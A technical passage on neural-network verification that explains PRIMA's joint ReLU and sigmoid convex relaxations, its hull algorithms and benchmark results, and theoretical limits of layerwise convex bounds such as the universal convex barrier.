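The joint constraints can only be as tight as this enclosure allows. In the small network, interval analysis would bound a + b and a − b by 4. The octahedron would then be the full box, where joint constraints are no tighter than separate triangles. PRIMA can tighten the octahedra by first narrowing the neurons' intervals with an LP or MILP solver, as RefineZono does.

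### The Split-Bound-Lift Method

Müller and colleagues illustrate this method on two ReLUs with inputs a and b and outputs p and q. The inputs are almost the same as in the small network, and the input shape is the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2 with its top cut off at b = 1.2.

The method first splits this shape along the line a = 0 and then splits each half along b = 0. Both ReLUs are linear in each of the four pieces:

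| Piece | Corners (a, b) | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0.8, 1.2), (0, 1.2) | a | b |
| a ≥ 0, b ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, −2) | a | 0 |
| a ≤ 0, b ≥ 0 | (0, 0), (−2, 0), (−0.8, 1.2), (0, 1.2) | 0 | b |
| a ≤ 0, b ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (−2, 0), (0, −2) | 0 | 0 |

The method then adds one output at a time and joins the pieces again, starting with q. Consider the two pieces with a ≤ 0. With q as a third coordinate, the upper piece becomes a tilted surface on which q = b, and the lower piece stays flat at q = 0. The convex hull of these two surfaces is

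a ≤ 0, q ≥ 0, q ≥ b,

q ≤ 0.375b + 0.75,

q ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2.

The bound 0.375b + 0.75 is the upper line of the ordinary triangle for an input between −2 and 1.2. The last inequality is new, and it contains a even though the network computes q from b alone. It holds because the diamond gets narrower as a approaches −2. At a = −2, b can only be 0, so q must be 0. The new inequality gives exactly this bound, while the triangle allows q to be up to 0.75.

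The two pieces with a ≥ 0 give the mirror image, with q ≤ 1 + (b − a)/2.

Next, the method adds p, which equals a in the right half and 0 in the left half. The hull of the two halves now lies in four dimensions:

p ≥ 0, p ≥ a, q ≥ 0, q ≥ b,

q ≤ 0.375b + 0.75,

p + q ≤ 1 + (a + b)/2.

The last line is the same joint constraint that Singh and colleagues derived from the full diamond, and it again limits p + q to 2. With only the two triangles, p + q could reach 2.75 on this input shape, at a = 2 and b = 0.

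Cutting off the top of the diamond adds just one inequality to kPoly's result, the upper line for q. The hull for the full diamond doesn't need a separate upper line because the joint constraint already implies one. Since p is at least 0 and at least a, it is at least a/2, and the joint constraint then gives q ≤ 1 + b/2. Once the cut limits b to at most 1.2, the triangle's line is lower than this, so it must be included separately.

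These six inequalities describe the exact hull, which has seven corners. Each is a corner from the table together with its true ReLU outputs.

A direct computation would add p and q to all four pieces at once and find the hull of the result in four dimensions. The Split-Bound-Lift Method instead computes two hulls in three dimensions and one in four. For a group of three, it computes four hulls in four dimensions, two in five and one in six. Shapes with fewer dimensions generally have fewer corners and inequalities, so joining them is faster. The algorithm that PRIMA uses for each hull is also more precise in fewer dimensions.

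### Turning a hull into an intersection

A bounded polyhedron can be described by listing its corners (the vertex description) or the inequalities that its points satisfy (the half-space description). Combining the corner lists of two polyhedra is enough to describe their convex hull, and combining their lists of inequalities is enough to describe their intersection. Converting one description into the other is hard, but an LP solver needs inequalities.

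The double description method, from 1953, keeps a list of a polytope's vertices and a list of its constraints. It uses duality to turn the problem of computing the convex hull of two polytopes into one of computing an intersection.

Duality is easiest to see in a plane with coordinates u and v. A pair of numbers (c, d) stands for the inequality cu + dv ≤ 1. The dual of a shape is the set of all pairs (c, d) whose inequality holds everywhere on the shape. For example, take

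- a square with |u| ≤ 1 and |v| ≤ 1, and
- a rectangle with |u| ≤ 2 and |v| ≤ 1/2.

The largest value of cu + dv on the square is |c| + |d|, so the square's dual is the diamond |c| + |d| ≤ 1. On the rectangle the largest value is 2|c| + |d|/2, so its dual is 2|c| + |d|/2 ≤ 1. Each corner of a dual corresponds to a side of the original shape. For instance, the corner (1, 0) of the square's dual corresponds to the square's side u = 1.

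An inequality holds on the hull of the two shapes exactly when it holds on both of them. The dual of the hull is therefore the intersection of the two duals, and the corners of this intersection are the inequalities that describe the hull. (This version of duality requires both shapes to contain the origin in their interior. PRIMA works with cones that have one extra dimension, which avoids the requirement.)

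### The Partial Double Description Method

The original double description method intersects the duals by adding the constraints of one to the other, one at a time, and recomputing all the corners after each step. The number of new corners at each step can be proportional to the square of the current number, so the total can grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

The Partial Double Description Method adds all the constraints in one batch:

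1. It sorts the corners of the first dual into those strictly inside the second dual, those on its boundary and those outside.
2. It shoots a ray from every inside corner towards every outside corner and records the point where the ray first meets a constraint of the second dual. It ignores later crossings because they lie outside the intersection.
3. It keeps the inside corners, the boundary corners and the recorded points.
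4. It repeats these steps with the two duals swapped and combines the results.
5. It removes points that look redundant.

For the square and the rectangle, the two directions give:

| Starting dual | Inside corners | Outside corners | Points found by ray-shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square's | (0, ±1) | (±1, 0) | (±1/3, ±2/3) |
| Rectangle's | (±1/2, 0) | (0, ±2) | (±1/3, ±2/3) |

These points represent the inequalities |v| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 2 and |u| + 2|v| ≤ 3, which describe the hull exactly. Each slanted side joins a corner of the square to a corner of the rectangle, such as (1, 1) to (2, 1/2).

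Running only one direction would miss a constraint. Starting only from the square's dual misses |u| ≤ 2, so the shape extends to u = 3. Starting only from the rectangle's dual misses |v| ≤ 1, so the shape extends to v = 1.5. Both shapes still contain the true hull but are larger than it. Müller and colleagues found that running both directions was crucial for precision.

The last step is necessary because the Split-Bound-Lift Method feeds the result of one hull computation into the next, and the number of points would otherwise keep growing. For each point, PRIMA records which constraints the point meets with equality. It removes the point if another point meets at least the same constraints with equality. In the example, this removes only the second copies of (±1/3, ±2/3). PRIMA always keeps one copy of each true corner. But if ray-shooting has missed some corners, the remaining points may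 include several in the interior of the same face, and PRIMA keeps only one of them, which can make the final shape larger. A stricter test for redundancy would avoid this, but it would require solving the full hull problem.

The method is "partial" because its list of constraints in dual space is exact, while its list of corners may be incomplete.

### Why the hull is sound, and when it is exact

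The method is sound if the computed shape contains the whole hull. In dual space, every recorded point lies on a segment between two points of the first dual, so it is in the first dual because that dual is convex. It also lies no further along the ray than the first constraint of the second dual that the ray meets, so it is in the second dual too. The inequality that the point represents therefore holds on both original shapes, and so on their hull.

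If the method misses a corner or removes a point, the final description has fewer or weaker inequalities. The shape gets larger, which can lead to an "unknown" answer but never to a false proof.

Müller and colleagues also state that the method is exact for polytopes of up to three dimensions. They argue that a corner of a three-dimensional intersection lies on three independent planes, each from one of the two duals. If all three come from the same dual, the corner was already a corner of that dual. If two come from one dual and one from the other, the corner lies where an edge of the first dual crosses a plane of the second, and a ray along that edge should find it. In four dimensions, a corner lies on four such boundaries. Two may come from each dual, so the corner need not lie on an edge of either.

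However, the proof assumes that one end of the edge lies inside the other dual, so that there is a corner from which to shoot the ray, and this is not always true. If the diamond |u| + |v| ≤ 1.5 replaces the rectangle in the example, the duals are |c| + |d| ≤ 1 and the box with |c| ≤ 2/3 and |d| ≤ 2/3. All four corners of each dual lie outside the other. The published pseudocode would therefore shoot no rays in either direction and return no points, although the intersection has eight corners. The result would still be sound, but it would contain no constraints.

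Even if the claim held in every case, it would not cover the groups of three neurons that PRIMA normally uses, because their first hulls already have four dimensions. The evidence for PRIMA's precision is therefore mainly experimental. For the roughly 360 groups of three that PRIMA used on one MNIST image, the approximate shapes had an average volume about 5% larger than the exact hulls. Single-neuron constraints gave a volume about four times as large.

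### Polynomial and exponential cost

Let n_a be the largest number of inequalities that describe either of the two polytopes, and n_v the largest number of corners. In the worst case, the Partial Double Description Method takes time proportional to

n_v · n_a⁴ + n_a² log(n_a²).

Most of this comes from the removal of redundant points. The n_a inequalities become corners in dual space. If half of them are inside and half outside, there are n_a²/4 rays in each direction, so the number of points is proportional to n_a². Comparing every pair of points takes about n_a⁴ comparisons, and each comparison has to go through up to n_v constraints. (The conference paper describes this growth as quadratic in n_a, but its formula has a fourth power, and the preprint by Müller and colleagues correctly calls it quartic.)

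The best exact algorithms take time proportional to

n_v log(n_v) + n_v^⌊d/2⌋,

where d is the number of dimensions and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. The exponent increases with the dimension, so the cost is exponential in d. PRIMA's exponents stay the same in any dimension.

Large groups still take a lot of computation because the inputs to the algorithm grow exponentially with group size. A group of k ReLUs has 2ᵏ pieces and an octahedron with 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities. For small groups, the worst-case formulas alone do not explain why PRIMA is faster. With three neurons, for example, d is 6 and the exact exponent is only 3.

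### Sigmoid, tanh and max pooling

To handle a new activation function, PRIMA needs a way to divide the function's input range into parts, and it needs linear bounds on the function in each part. For ReLUs, the two parts meet at zero and the bounds are exact.

For sigmoid and tanh, PRIMA splits the input interval at a point c and uses DeepPoly's lines on each side, choosing c to minimise the area between the lines. For a sigmoid with an input in [−2, 2], the best choice is c = 0. DeepPoly's tighter line, which joins the ends of the curve, can be used only when the sign of the input is known, as it is on each side of a split at 0. The area between the lines falls to exactly a quarter, from 1.37 to 0.34. For an input of −1, DeepPoly's lines allow outputs between 0.22 and 0.57 without the split, and between 0.22 and 0.31 with it. The true value is 0.27.

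PRIMA loses some of this gain when it joins the parts, because their hull is larger than the parts. Even an exact hull algorithm would not give the tightest shape here, because straight lines can't match the curve exactly.

The smooth functions also make the hull computation harder. At each corner of a piece, a ReLU has one output value, but a sigmoid has two, one on the lower line and one on the upper line. Each additional output doubles the number of corners, so a direct computation for three sigmoid neurons must handle eight times as many corners as the input pieces have.

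Max pooling takes several inputs, so PRIMA divides the input space into regions instead of intervals. There is one region for each input, in which that input is at least as large as all the others and the output equals it exactly. For z = max(r, t), with r and t both between 0 and 1, joining the regions r ≥ t and t ≥ r gives

z ≥ r, z ≥ t, z ≤ 1, z ≤ r + t.

DeepPoly's upper bound in this case is the constant 1. When r and t are both 0.2, the new inequality lowers the bound to 0.4. But the number of combinations of regions grows quickly. Three pooling neurons with four inputs each have 64, compared with eight for three ReLUs.

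### How long the hulls take

For a group of four ReLUs, PRIMA takes less than 50 milliseconds, while computing the exact hull takes several minutes. For three sigmoid or tanh neurons, the direct computation can also take minutes, while PRIMA takes 10 milliseconds. A verifier needs hundreds of groups per image, so this speedup makes joint bounds practical for smooth activation functions.

Müller and colleagues compared the two approaches in more detail on groups of three ReLUs, where exact hulls are feasible. On the single MNIST image mentioned above, PRIMA computed the constraints about 200 times faster on average and produced an average of 44 per group instead of 156. Its constraints enclosed only 5% more volume, so most of the inequalities in an exact hull must cut off very little.

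They also measured how much each of the two algorithms contributes, using 100 images and the 5 × 100 network:

| Hull computation | Average time per image |
|---|---|
| Direct, exact | 133.3 s |
| Split-Bound-Lift with exact hulls | 107.0 s |
| Split-Bound-Lift with the Partial Double Description Method | 15.5 s |

All three versions proved the same number of properties. Splitting the problem into lower dimensions reduced runtime by only about 20% by itself, and most of the speedup came from combining it with the approximate hulls.

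When PRIMA also used an LP solver to refine the neurons' intervals, it proved three more properties with approximate hulls than with exact ones, and the time per image fell from 313 to 99.8 seconds. Looser hulls can give better results because the solver has fewer constraints to process and reaches its time limit less often.

*Convex Hull Approximation for Activation Functions* (2025) speeds up the hull step further. Its method is on average 400 times faster than PRIMA's on functions such as sigmoid, tanh and max pooling, and it produces about half as many constraints. It can process up to eight input dimensions in 10 seconds.

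### The final linear program

PRIMA tries to avoid the linear program altogether. It first runs DeepPoly or GPUPoly, and if this proves the property, it stops. Otherwise it builds an LP with variables for the inputs and outputs of every layer:

- Affine layers and stable ReLUs become equations, which are exact.
- Each unstable neuron gets its single-neuron constraints, such as the triangle.
- Each group adds its joint constraints.

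A point belongs to the shape for the whole layer if it satisfies the inequalities of every group, so PRIMA puts all the inequalities in one list and does no further processing of the groups.

To prove local robustness, the solver minimises the same score differences that DeepPoly bounds, and the proof succeeds if every minimum is positive.

If a minimum is not positive, PRIMA runs the real network on the input from the solver's solution to check whether it is a true counterexample or only a result of the approximation. If the query is still undecided, PRIMA can tighten the neurons' intervals and recompute the joint constraints, or describe some ReLUs exactly in a MILP. It normally restricts the MILP to the second activation layer of fully connected networks and to the last one or two layers of convolutional ones. The SRI Lab recommends limits of 10 seconds for each solver call that refines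 a neuron and 100 seconds for the final LP.

Computing the joint constraints takes most of the running time with exact hulls, but with PRIMA's algorithms it takes about half on the 5 × 100 network and only 7% on a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with 4,852 neurons. The LP solver becomes the bottleneck on larger networks because the LP covers the whole network, while a hull always involves only three neurons. Refining the neurons' intervals adds to the solver's work because it requires solving separate problems for the lower and upper bounds of many neurons.

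At 44 joint constraints per group, 360 groups add about 16,000 inequalities to the LP, while exact hulls would add about 56,000. Müller and colleagues found that the smaller set made the final LP eight times faster to solve. PRIMA uses Gurobi, a commercial solver that runs on CPUs. They suggest combining their constraints with the much faster GPU-based solver in Beta-CROWN.

A faster hull algorithm therefore saves little time on large networks unless it also produces fewer constraints. Ma, Li and Bai (2024), in *ReLU Hull Approximation*, built such an algorithm into PRIMA. It reduced the number of constraints for the LP solver by up to half, and the verification results were comparable to or better than those of the leading verifiers.

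## What PRIMA verified and what joint bounds cannot prove

PRIMA proved robustness for more images than kPoly on all nine networks that Singh and colleagues had used to test kPoly, but it left hundreds of images undecided on fully connected networks with ordinary training. Better engineering can reduce that number, but later theoretical work shows that there are true properties that no method of this kind can prove, however many neurons it bounds together.

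### ReLU networks

Müller and colleagues kept the kPoly set-up, with the first 1,000 test images of each dataset and the same radii. They ran the fully connected networks on a 20-core Intel Xeon processor. For the convolutional ones, they used an Intel i9-9900K and an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti, since PRIMA starts with GPUPoly on those networks. They also compared PRIMA with OptC2V, a verifier from *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. These are the counts in the published 2022 paper:

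| Data | Network | Training | ε | kPoly | OptC2V | PRIMA | PRIMA time | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 × 100 | ordinary | 0.026 | 441 | 429 | 510 | 159 s | 842 |
| MNIST | 8 × 100 | ordinary | 0.026 | 369 | 384 | 428 | 301 s | 820 |
| MNIST | 5 × 200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 574 | 601 | 690 | 224 s | 901 |
| MNIST | 8 × 200 | ordinary | 0.015 | 506 | 528 | 612 | 395 s | 911 |
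| MNIST | ConvSmall | ordinary | 0.12 | 347 | 436 | 640 | 51 s | 733 |
| MNIST | ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.3 | 736 | 771 | 775 | 5.5 s | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvSmall | PGD | 2/255 | 399 | 398 | 458 | 16 s | 481 |
| CIFAR-10 | ConvBig | PGD | 2/255 | 459 | – | 482 | 128 s | 550 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | certified | 8/255 | 245 | – | 248 | 1.9 s | 248 |

PRIMA's largest gain was on the MNIST ConvSmall network, where it proved 204 more images robust than OptC2V did in about the same time. On the 5 × 100 network, it proved 69 more than kPoly, but this left 332 images for which no method had found either a robustness proof or an adversarial example.

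PRIMA reached 61% of the upper bound on the 5 × 100 network but only 52% on the 8 × 100 network, which has three more layers in which errors can build up. It reached 95% on the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network and decided every image on ResNet. However, ResNet is very easy to verify. It classifies only 290 of the 1,000 images correctly, and Müller and colleagues note that its training regularized it so heavily that even a complete MILP verifier can handle it.

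Speed comparisons are rough. The kPoly times in the published comparison are the same as in the 2019 paper, and the OptC2V times also come from earlier work because OptC2V's code was never public. Some differences are still too large for hardware to explain. On the 8 × 200 network, for example, OptC2V averaged 3,451 seconds per image and PRIMA averaged 395.

ERAN's repository still uses the old name 6 × 100 for the 5 × 100 network. The SRI Lab also distributes a different network named 5 × 100, which has the same number of units but was trained with DiffAI.

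### PRIMA and β-CROWN

β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier that runs entirely on a GPU, was PRIMA's strongest competitor in 2021. Müller and colleagues compared the two on 100 CIFAR-10 images that the β-CROWN researchers had selected at random, at ε = 2/255:

| Network | Neurons | β-CROWN | β-CROWN time | PRIMA | PRIMA time | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Mix | 6,244 | 43 | 209 s | 57 | 53 s | 68 |
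| CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 46 | 234 s | 43 | 260 s | 81 |

PRIMA was clearly better on the smaller network, but the two were about equal on the larger one, where they differed by only three images in 100. Müller and colleagues attribute the change to PRIMA's CPU-based LP solver, which is the bottleneck on large networks.

In the 2021 preprint, β-CROWN verified 462 images on the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network and PRIMA verified 446, with an upper bound of 482. The published paper omits this comparison. Müller and colleagues explain that they could not run the public version of β-CROWN on the kPoly networks without soundness issues. Some of its proofs on those networks may therefore have been wrong, so the 462 figure is not safe to quote.

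Several of PRIMA's own results also depend on where one looks. The SRI Lab lists these counts in the ERAN repository:

| Network | Repository | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST 8 × 200 | 624 of 911 | 612 of 911 |
| MNIST ConvSmall | 598 of 746 | 640 of 733 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 446 of 482 | 458 of 481 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig | 483 of 613 | 482 of 550 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 249 of 253 | 248 of 248 |
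| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 50 of 69 | 57 of 68 |

Most upper bounds are lower in the published paper, presumably because the researchers had found more counterexamples by then. In the ResNet row, PRIMA is listed as verifying 249 images, but counterexamples leave only 248 that could be verified, which would be impossible if both figures came from the same experiment. The two experiments probably differed, because the repository also reports one fewer correctly classified image.

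For CNN-A-Mix, the preprint and the published paper both report 57 proved images. The repository reports 50, with an average time of 21 seconds per image instead of 53, so its result most likely comes from a configuration that uses less computation. The published 57 better represents what PRIMA can do, as long as it is quoted with the 53 seconds. Both counts are higher than β-CROWN's 43 on this network.

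### Sigmoid and tanh networks

There was no joint method for smooth activation functions before PRIMA, so Müller and colleagues compared it with DeepPoly. They used 100 MNIST images and networks with ordinary training:

| Activation | Network | ε | DeepPoly | PRIMA | DeepPoly time | PRIMA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 38 | 61 | 0.3 s | 73 s |
| tanh | 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 18 | 52 | 0.4 s | 186 s |
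| tanh | 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 39 | 68 | 0.6 s | 170 s |
| tanh | ConvSmall | 0.005 | 16 | 30 | 0.4 s | 28 s |
| sigmoid | 6 × 100 | 0.015 | 30 | 53 | 0.3 s | 97 s |
| sigmoid | 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 38 | 56 | 0.5 s | 336 s |
| sigmoid | 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 43 | 73 | 1.0 s | 267 s |
| sigmoid | ConvSmall | 0.014 | 30 | 51 | 0.5 s | 47 s |

(These 6 × 100 networks really do have six layers of 100 neurons.)

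PRIMA proved 14 to 34 more images robust per network but took roughly 70 to 670 times as long. Müller and colleagues chose each radius so that DeepPoly would prove fewer than half of the images. That is a reasonable way to find hard cases, but the gains would be smaller at radii where DeepPoly already succeeds on most images. On the fully connected networks, PRIMA also refined the neurons' intervals with a solver, so the joint bounds account for only part of the improvement there. The comparison also gives no upper bounds from attacks, so it is hard to tell how many of the unproved images are robust.

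### A steering network

The largest experiment used DAVE, a network architecture from Nvidia that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. It has 107,032 neurons and over 27 million connections. Müller and colleagues trained it with PGD on a public driving dataset from Udacity and tested it on every twentieth image in a test set of 1,974.

DAVE's output is an angle, so there is no class to preserve. The verifier instead computes a range that must contain every angle the network can predict when each pixel changes by up to ε. The end of this range that lies further from the correct angle gives a certified maximum error for the image. An attack gives a lower estimate of the same maximum. The average error on unaltered images was 7.37°, and the results with altered images were:

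| ε | Error under attack | Certified error, GPUPoly | Certified error, PRIMA | Width of range, GPUPoly | Width of range, PRIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 9.41° | 10.35° | 10.17° | 5.75° | 5.30° |
| 2/255 | 11.46° | 18.35° | 17.05° | 19.63° | 17.03° |

At both radii, PRIMA closed about a fifth of the gap between GPUPoly's certified error and the error under attack. It took 154 and 240 seconds per image, while GPUPoly took about two. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that GPUPoly is good enough at the smaller radius. At the larger radius, a certified range 17° wide only loosely constrains where the car would go. The experiment shows that joint bounds can be computed for a network of this size and for a task other than classification.

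### Would larger groups close the gap?

On the 5 × 100 network, neither groups of four nor more overlap between groups helped. Müller and colleagues also varied the other parts of PRIMA on the same 100 MNIST images. The network classifies 99 of them correctly, and nine of those have known counterexamples, so any verifier could prove at most 90.

| Joint bounds | Refinement of intervals | MILP for the last two layers | Proved | Time |
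|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | none | no | 21 | 2.6 s |
| yes | none | no | 28 | 17 s |
| no | LP | no | 27 | 24 s |
| yes | LP | no | 45 | 99 s |
| yes | LP and MILP | no | 54 | 115 s |
| yes | LP and MILP | yes | 60 | 189 s |

Compared with triangles alone, adding joint bounds verifies seven more images, and refining the intervals with an LP verifies six more. Doing both verifies 24 more. The combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains because narrower intervals tighten the joint constraints, and tighter constraints let the solver narrow the next layer's intervals further.

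The evidence therefore favours better information about each group's inputs over larger groups, but it is limited to one small network and groups of at most four neurons. It does not rule out that groups of 20 neurons, or a single group for the whole layer, would prove every true property. Computing the hulls of such groups is not feasible, but we can reason about what they would prove.

### Which functions a relaxation can bound exactly

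Different ReLU networks can compute the same function, as ReLU(x) and x + ReLU(−x) do. A relaxation may be exact on one of these networks and loose on another. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* therefore studies which functions can be computed by at least one network that a given relaxation bounds exactly, meaning that the computed range equals the true range on every box of inputs.

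For continuous functions of one variable that consist of finitely many straight pieces, the answers are:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Joint, whole layer | yes | yes | yes |

Interval analysis already fails on the absolute value |x|, which no ReLU network can compute in a form that intervals bound exactly.

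Joint bounds can be exact for every function in this class, using a network with a single hidden layer. Such a function equals a linear term plus a weighted sum of ReLUs, one for each bend, so the output is linear in the input and the ReLU outputs. If the relaxation takes the convex hull of the whole layer, the output's largest and smallest values occur at corners of the hull. Each corner is a combination of input and ReLU outputs that the network can produce, so the network attains both bounds.

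A simple example is the network that outputs p − p′, where both neurons compute ReLU(a), so the output is always 0. For a in [−2, 2], triangles bound the output by [−1, 1], because they allow p = 1 and p′ = 0 at a = 0. The joint hull contains only points with p = p′, so it bounds the output at 0.

This result needs every ReLU of the layer in one group. It is not a guarantee for PRIMA, which uses groups of three.

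With two variables, triangles already fail on the maximum. The proof assumes that some finite network computes max(x₁, x₂) and that triangles bound it exactly on every box. It then derives a contradiction:

1. The network has finitely many ReLUs, so it divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Somewhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ there must be a small square in which every ReLU either never switches or switches exactly on the diagonal.
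2. Inside this square, all the ReLUs that switch can be merged into one. The result is a network b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + α·ReLU(x₁ − x₂), whose triangle bounds are at least as tight as those of the original.
3. This expression equals the maximum only if it is x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).
4. For that network, the triangle's upper bound is too high by half the side of the square, which contradicts the assumption.

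The failure is striking because the maximum is easy to bound directly. It never decreases when an input increases, so evaluating it at the lower and upper corners of a box gives its exact range.

kPoly and PRIMA fall back on triangles for x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), because they group only unstable neurons. Mao and colleagues show that a joint relaxation succeeds if it can also link the ReLU to the stable neuron that carries x₂. Let c stand for ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs in [0, 1]. Then c is at most 1 − x₂, because x₁ is at most 1 and 1 − x₂ is never negative. Adding x₂ gives an upper bound of exactly 1, where triangles give 1.5.

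### The universal convex barrier

Joint bounds are thus strictly more powerful than single-neuron bounds. Mao and colleagues then ask whether they are also complete. They study the best possible layerwise relaxation, which encloses each layer in the convex hull of all the input-output pairs it can produce from the inputs it receives. This amounts to treating the whole layer as a single group, with no error from octahedra or approximate hulls. The convex constraints of kPoly and PRIMA can never be tighter than this relaxation.

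Their first example has two inputs x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The first layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes

y = |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

where each absolute value |t| is ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t).

If u₁ and u₂ are both positive, their sum is −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1. The pairs (u₁, u₂) that the network can produce therefore fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), plus two thin spikes along the axes that reach (2, 0) and (0, 2). In the triangle, y equals 2 − u₁ − u₂, which is at least 1. On a spike, one of the two values is 0, and that value alone contributes 1 to y. So the true minimum of y is 1.

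| Input (x₁, x₂) | u₁ | u₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| none | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The point (1, 1) lies halfway between the tips of the two spikes, so any convex shape that contains both tips also contains this point, although no input produces it. A layerwise relaxation passes only this convex shape to the next layer, and later layers cannot remove the point. The lower bound on y is therefore at most 0, and because y is a sum of ReLUs, it is exactly 0. A verifier that relies on layerwise convex bounds cannot prove that y is at least 0.5, even with unlimited computing time.

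The example needs two ReLU layers. With only one, the output is a linear function over the hull, so the bounds are exact. This is why kPoly found the true maximum of 2 on the small network used throughout.

The error can be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the output by 1,000 raises the true minimum to 1,000 and leaves the bound at 0. That example only changes the units, but Mao and colleagues also prove that the computed range can be arbitrarily many times wider than the true range, which rescaling cannot achieve. Both results hold for any input region that is a convex polytope with more than one point.

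Bounding several consecutive layers together does not remove this limit. A relaxation that covers the whole network at once is exact by definition, but one that covers 90% of the layers is not enough. Mao and colleagues show this by inserting layers between the two halves of the network that pass their values on unchanged. With enough of these layers, no jointly bounded block includes parts of both halves, so the first half can again pass on only a convex shape.

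The example has five layers, counting affine and ReLU steps separately. The construction adds seven identity layers to defeat a relaxation that covers half of the network, and 55 to defeat one that covers 90%. The result also extends to sigmoid and tanh networks. Mao and colleagues call it the universal convex barrier, because the "single-neuron" barrier that Salman and colleagues described applies to every convex relaxation that covers less than the whole network. They formalized all their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

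### Rewriting the network

One way around the barrier is to change the network without changing its function. If the true outputs on a region range from m to n, one can append the layers

m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n).

This leaves outputs between m and n unchanged and clips those outside that range. The best layerwise relaxation then gives exact bounds. A ReLU's output never decreases as its input rises, and never rises faster than the input, so the difference between the two ReLUs stays between 0 and n − m. Joint bounds preserve this limit. In the example, m is 1 and n is 2, and the lower bound rises from 0 to 1.

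The construction requires knowing m and n, which are what the verifier is supposed to find. Mao and colleagues agree that it is not practical. They present it as evidence that joint bounds do not restrict which functions a network can express, and say that single-neuron relaxations do.

That contrast is weaker than it looks. The impossibility theorem for triangles demands one network that is exact on every box, whereas the clipped network only has to be exact on one region that is known in advance. Under this easier requirement, even interval analysis succeeds with a slightly different clip:

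m + ReLU(n − m − ReLU(n − y)).

In the example, interval analysis bounds y by [0, 4]. The inner ReLU then lies in [0, 2], the outer one in [0, 1], and the output in [1, 2], which is exact. For the maximum of two numbers, a single network works for every box, so it is better evidence for joint bounds.

### Partitioning the input

The other way out is to split the input region and bound each part separately. Mao and colleagues prove that the best layerwise relaxation is exact if every part keeps a convex image through all the layers. For the example, three parts are enough:

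- Where both first-layer ReLUs are active, the image is the triangle.
- Where the second ReLU is inactive, the image is the spike along one axis, extended to the origin.
- Where the first ReLU is inactive, the image is the same shape along the other axis.

The lower bound on each of the three parts is 1, which completes the proof. Joint bounds aren't needed, because the triangle relaxation also gives 1 on each part. On the first part y equals 3 + 2x₁, and on each of the others one absolute value is exactly 1 and the other cannot be negative. So after two splits, a relaxation that needs much less computation succeeds on a network where the best possible layerwise relaxation fails without them.

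However, joint bounds can reduce the number of splits. Mao and colleagues consider a network that computes the maximum of d numbers by comparing them one after another. A verifier that splits ReLUs and bounds each case with DeepPoly must check 2^(d−1) cases to get exact bounds, or 524,288 for 20 numbers. The joint relaxation gets exact bounds without splitting, and its number of constraints grows in proportion to d.

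For general networks, Mao and colleagues prove that the best layerwise relaxation never needs more cases than a single-neuron one in the worst order of splitting. In this comparison, the layerwise method may stop as soon as the images are convex, while the single-neuron method has to split until every ReLU is stable. Real verifiers stop earlier, once the bound proves the property. The theorem also compares the number of cases rather than running time, and each layerwise case would require computing the convex hull of entire layers. The result is a reason to try fast joint bounds inside branch and bound, as Mao and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't show that these bounds would make the search faster.

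### Worst cases and trained networks

The barrier theorem shows that every convex relaxation fails badly on some network. Mao and colleagues construct these networks specifically to make the relaxation fail. Some have an output that is smallest exactly where the convex hull contains impossible points, and others have dozens of layers that do nothing. The theorem does not establish how often training produces similar networks.

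PRIMA's results suggest that the barrier's effect depends heavily on the network. PRIMA decided every image on the certified ResNet and came within 23 images of the upper bound on the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network, so the barrier can have prevented few proofs, if any, on those two networks. On the 5 × 100 network, PRIMA left 332 images undecided. For each one, PRIMA's groups and octahedra may be too loose, the property may be true but impossible to prove with any layerwise convex bound, or there may be a counterexample that no attack has found.

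The experiment with 100 images partly separates these explanations. Refining the intervals with an LP raised the number of proofs from 28 to 45. That method is also a layerwise convex relaxation, so those 17 images had been undecided only because PRIMA's bounds were looser than necessary. The next 15 proofs used a MILP, which is not subject to the barrier. It is unknown whether a better convex relaxation could have proved those 15, or any of the 30 images that remained, because finding out would require convex hulls in up to 200 dimensions.

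## Branch and bound overtakes ERAN, 2021 to 2026

PRIMA computes one precise bound over the whole input region to try to prove a property. The verifiers that overtook it split the region into many cases and compute a looser bound for each. The most influential is β-CROWN, published in 2021. The tool built on it, α,β-CROWN, won the yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2021 and was still winning it in 2026.

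### How β-CROWN bounds one case

β-CROWN starts from the bounds that DeepPoly and CROWN compute by back-substitution, and adds two sets of adjustable numbers.

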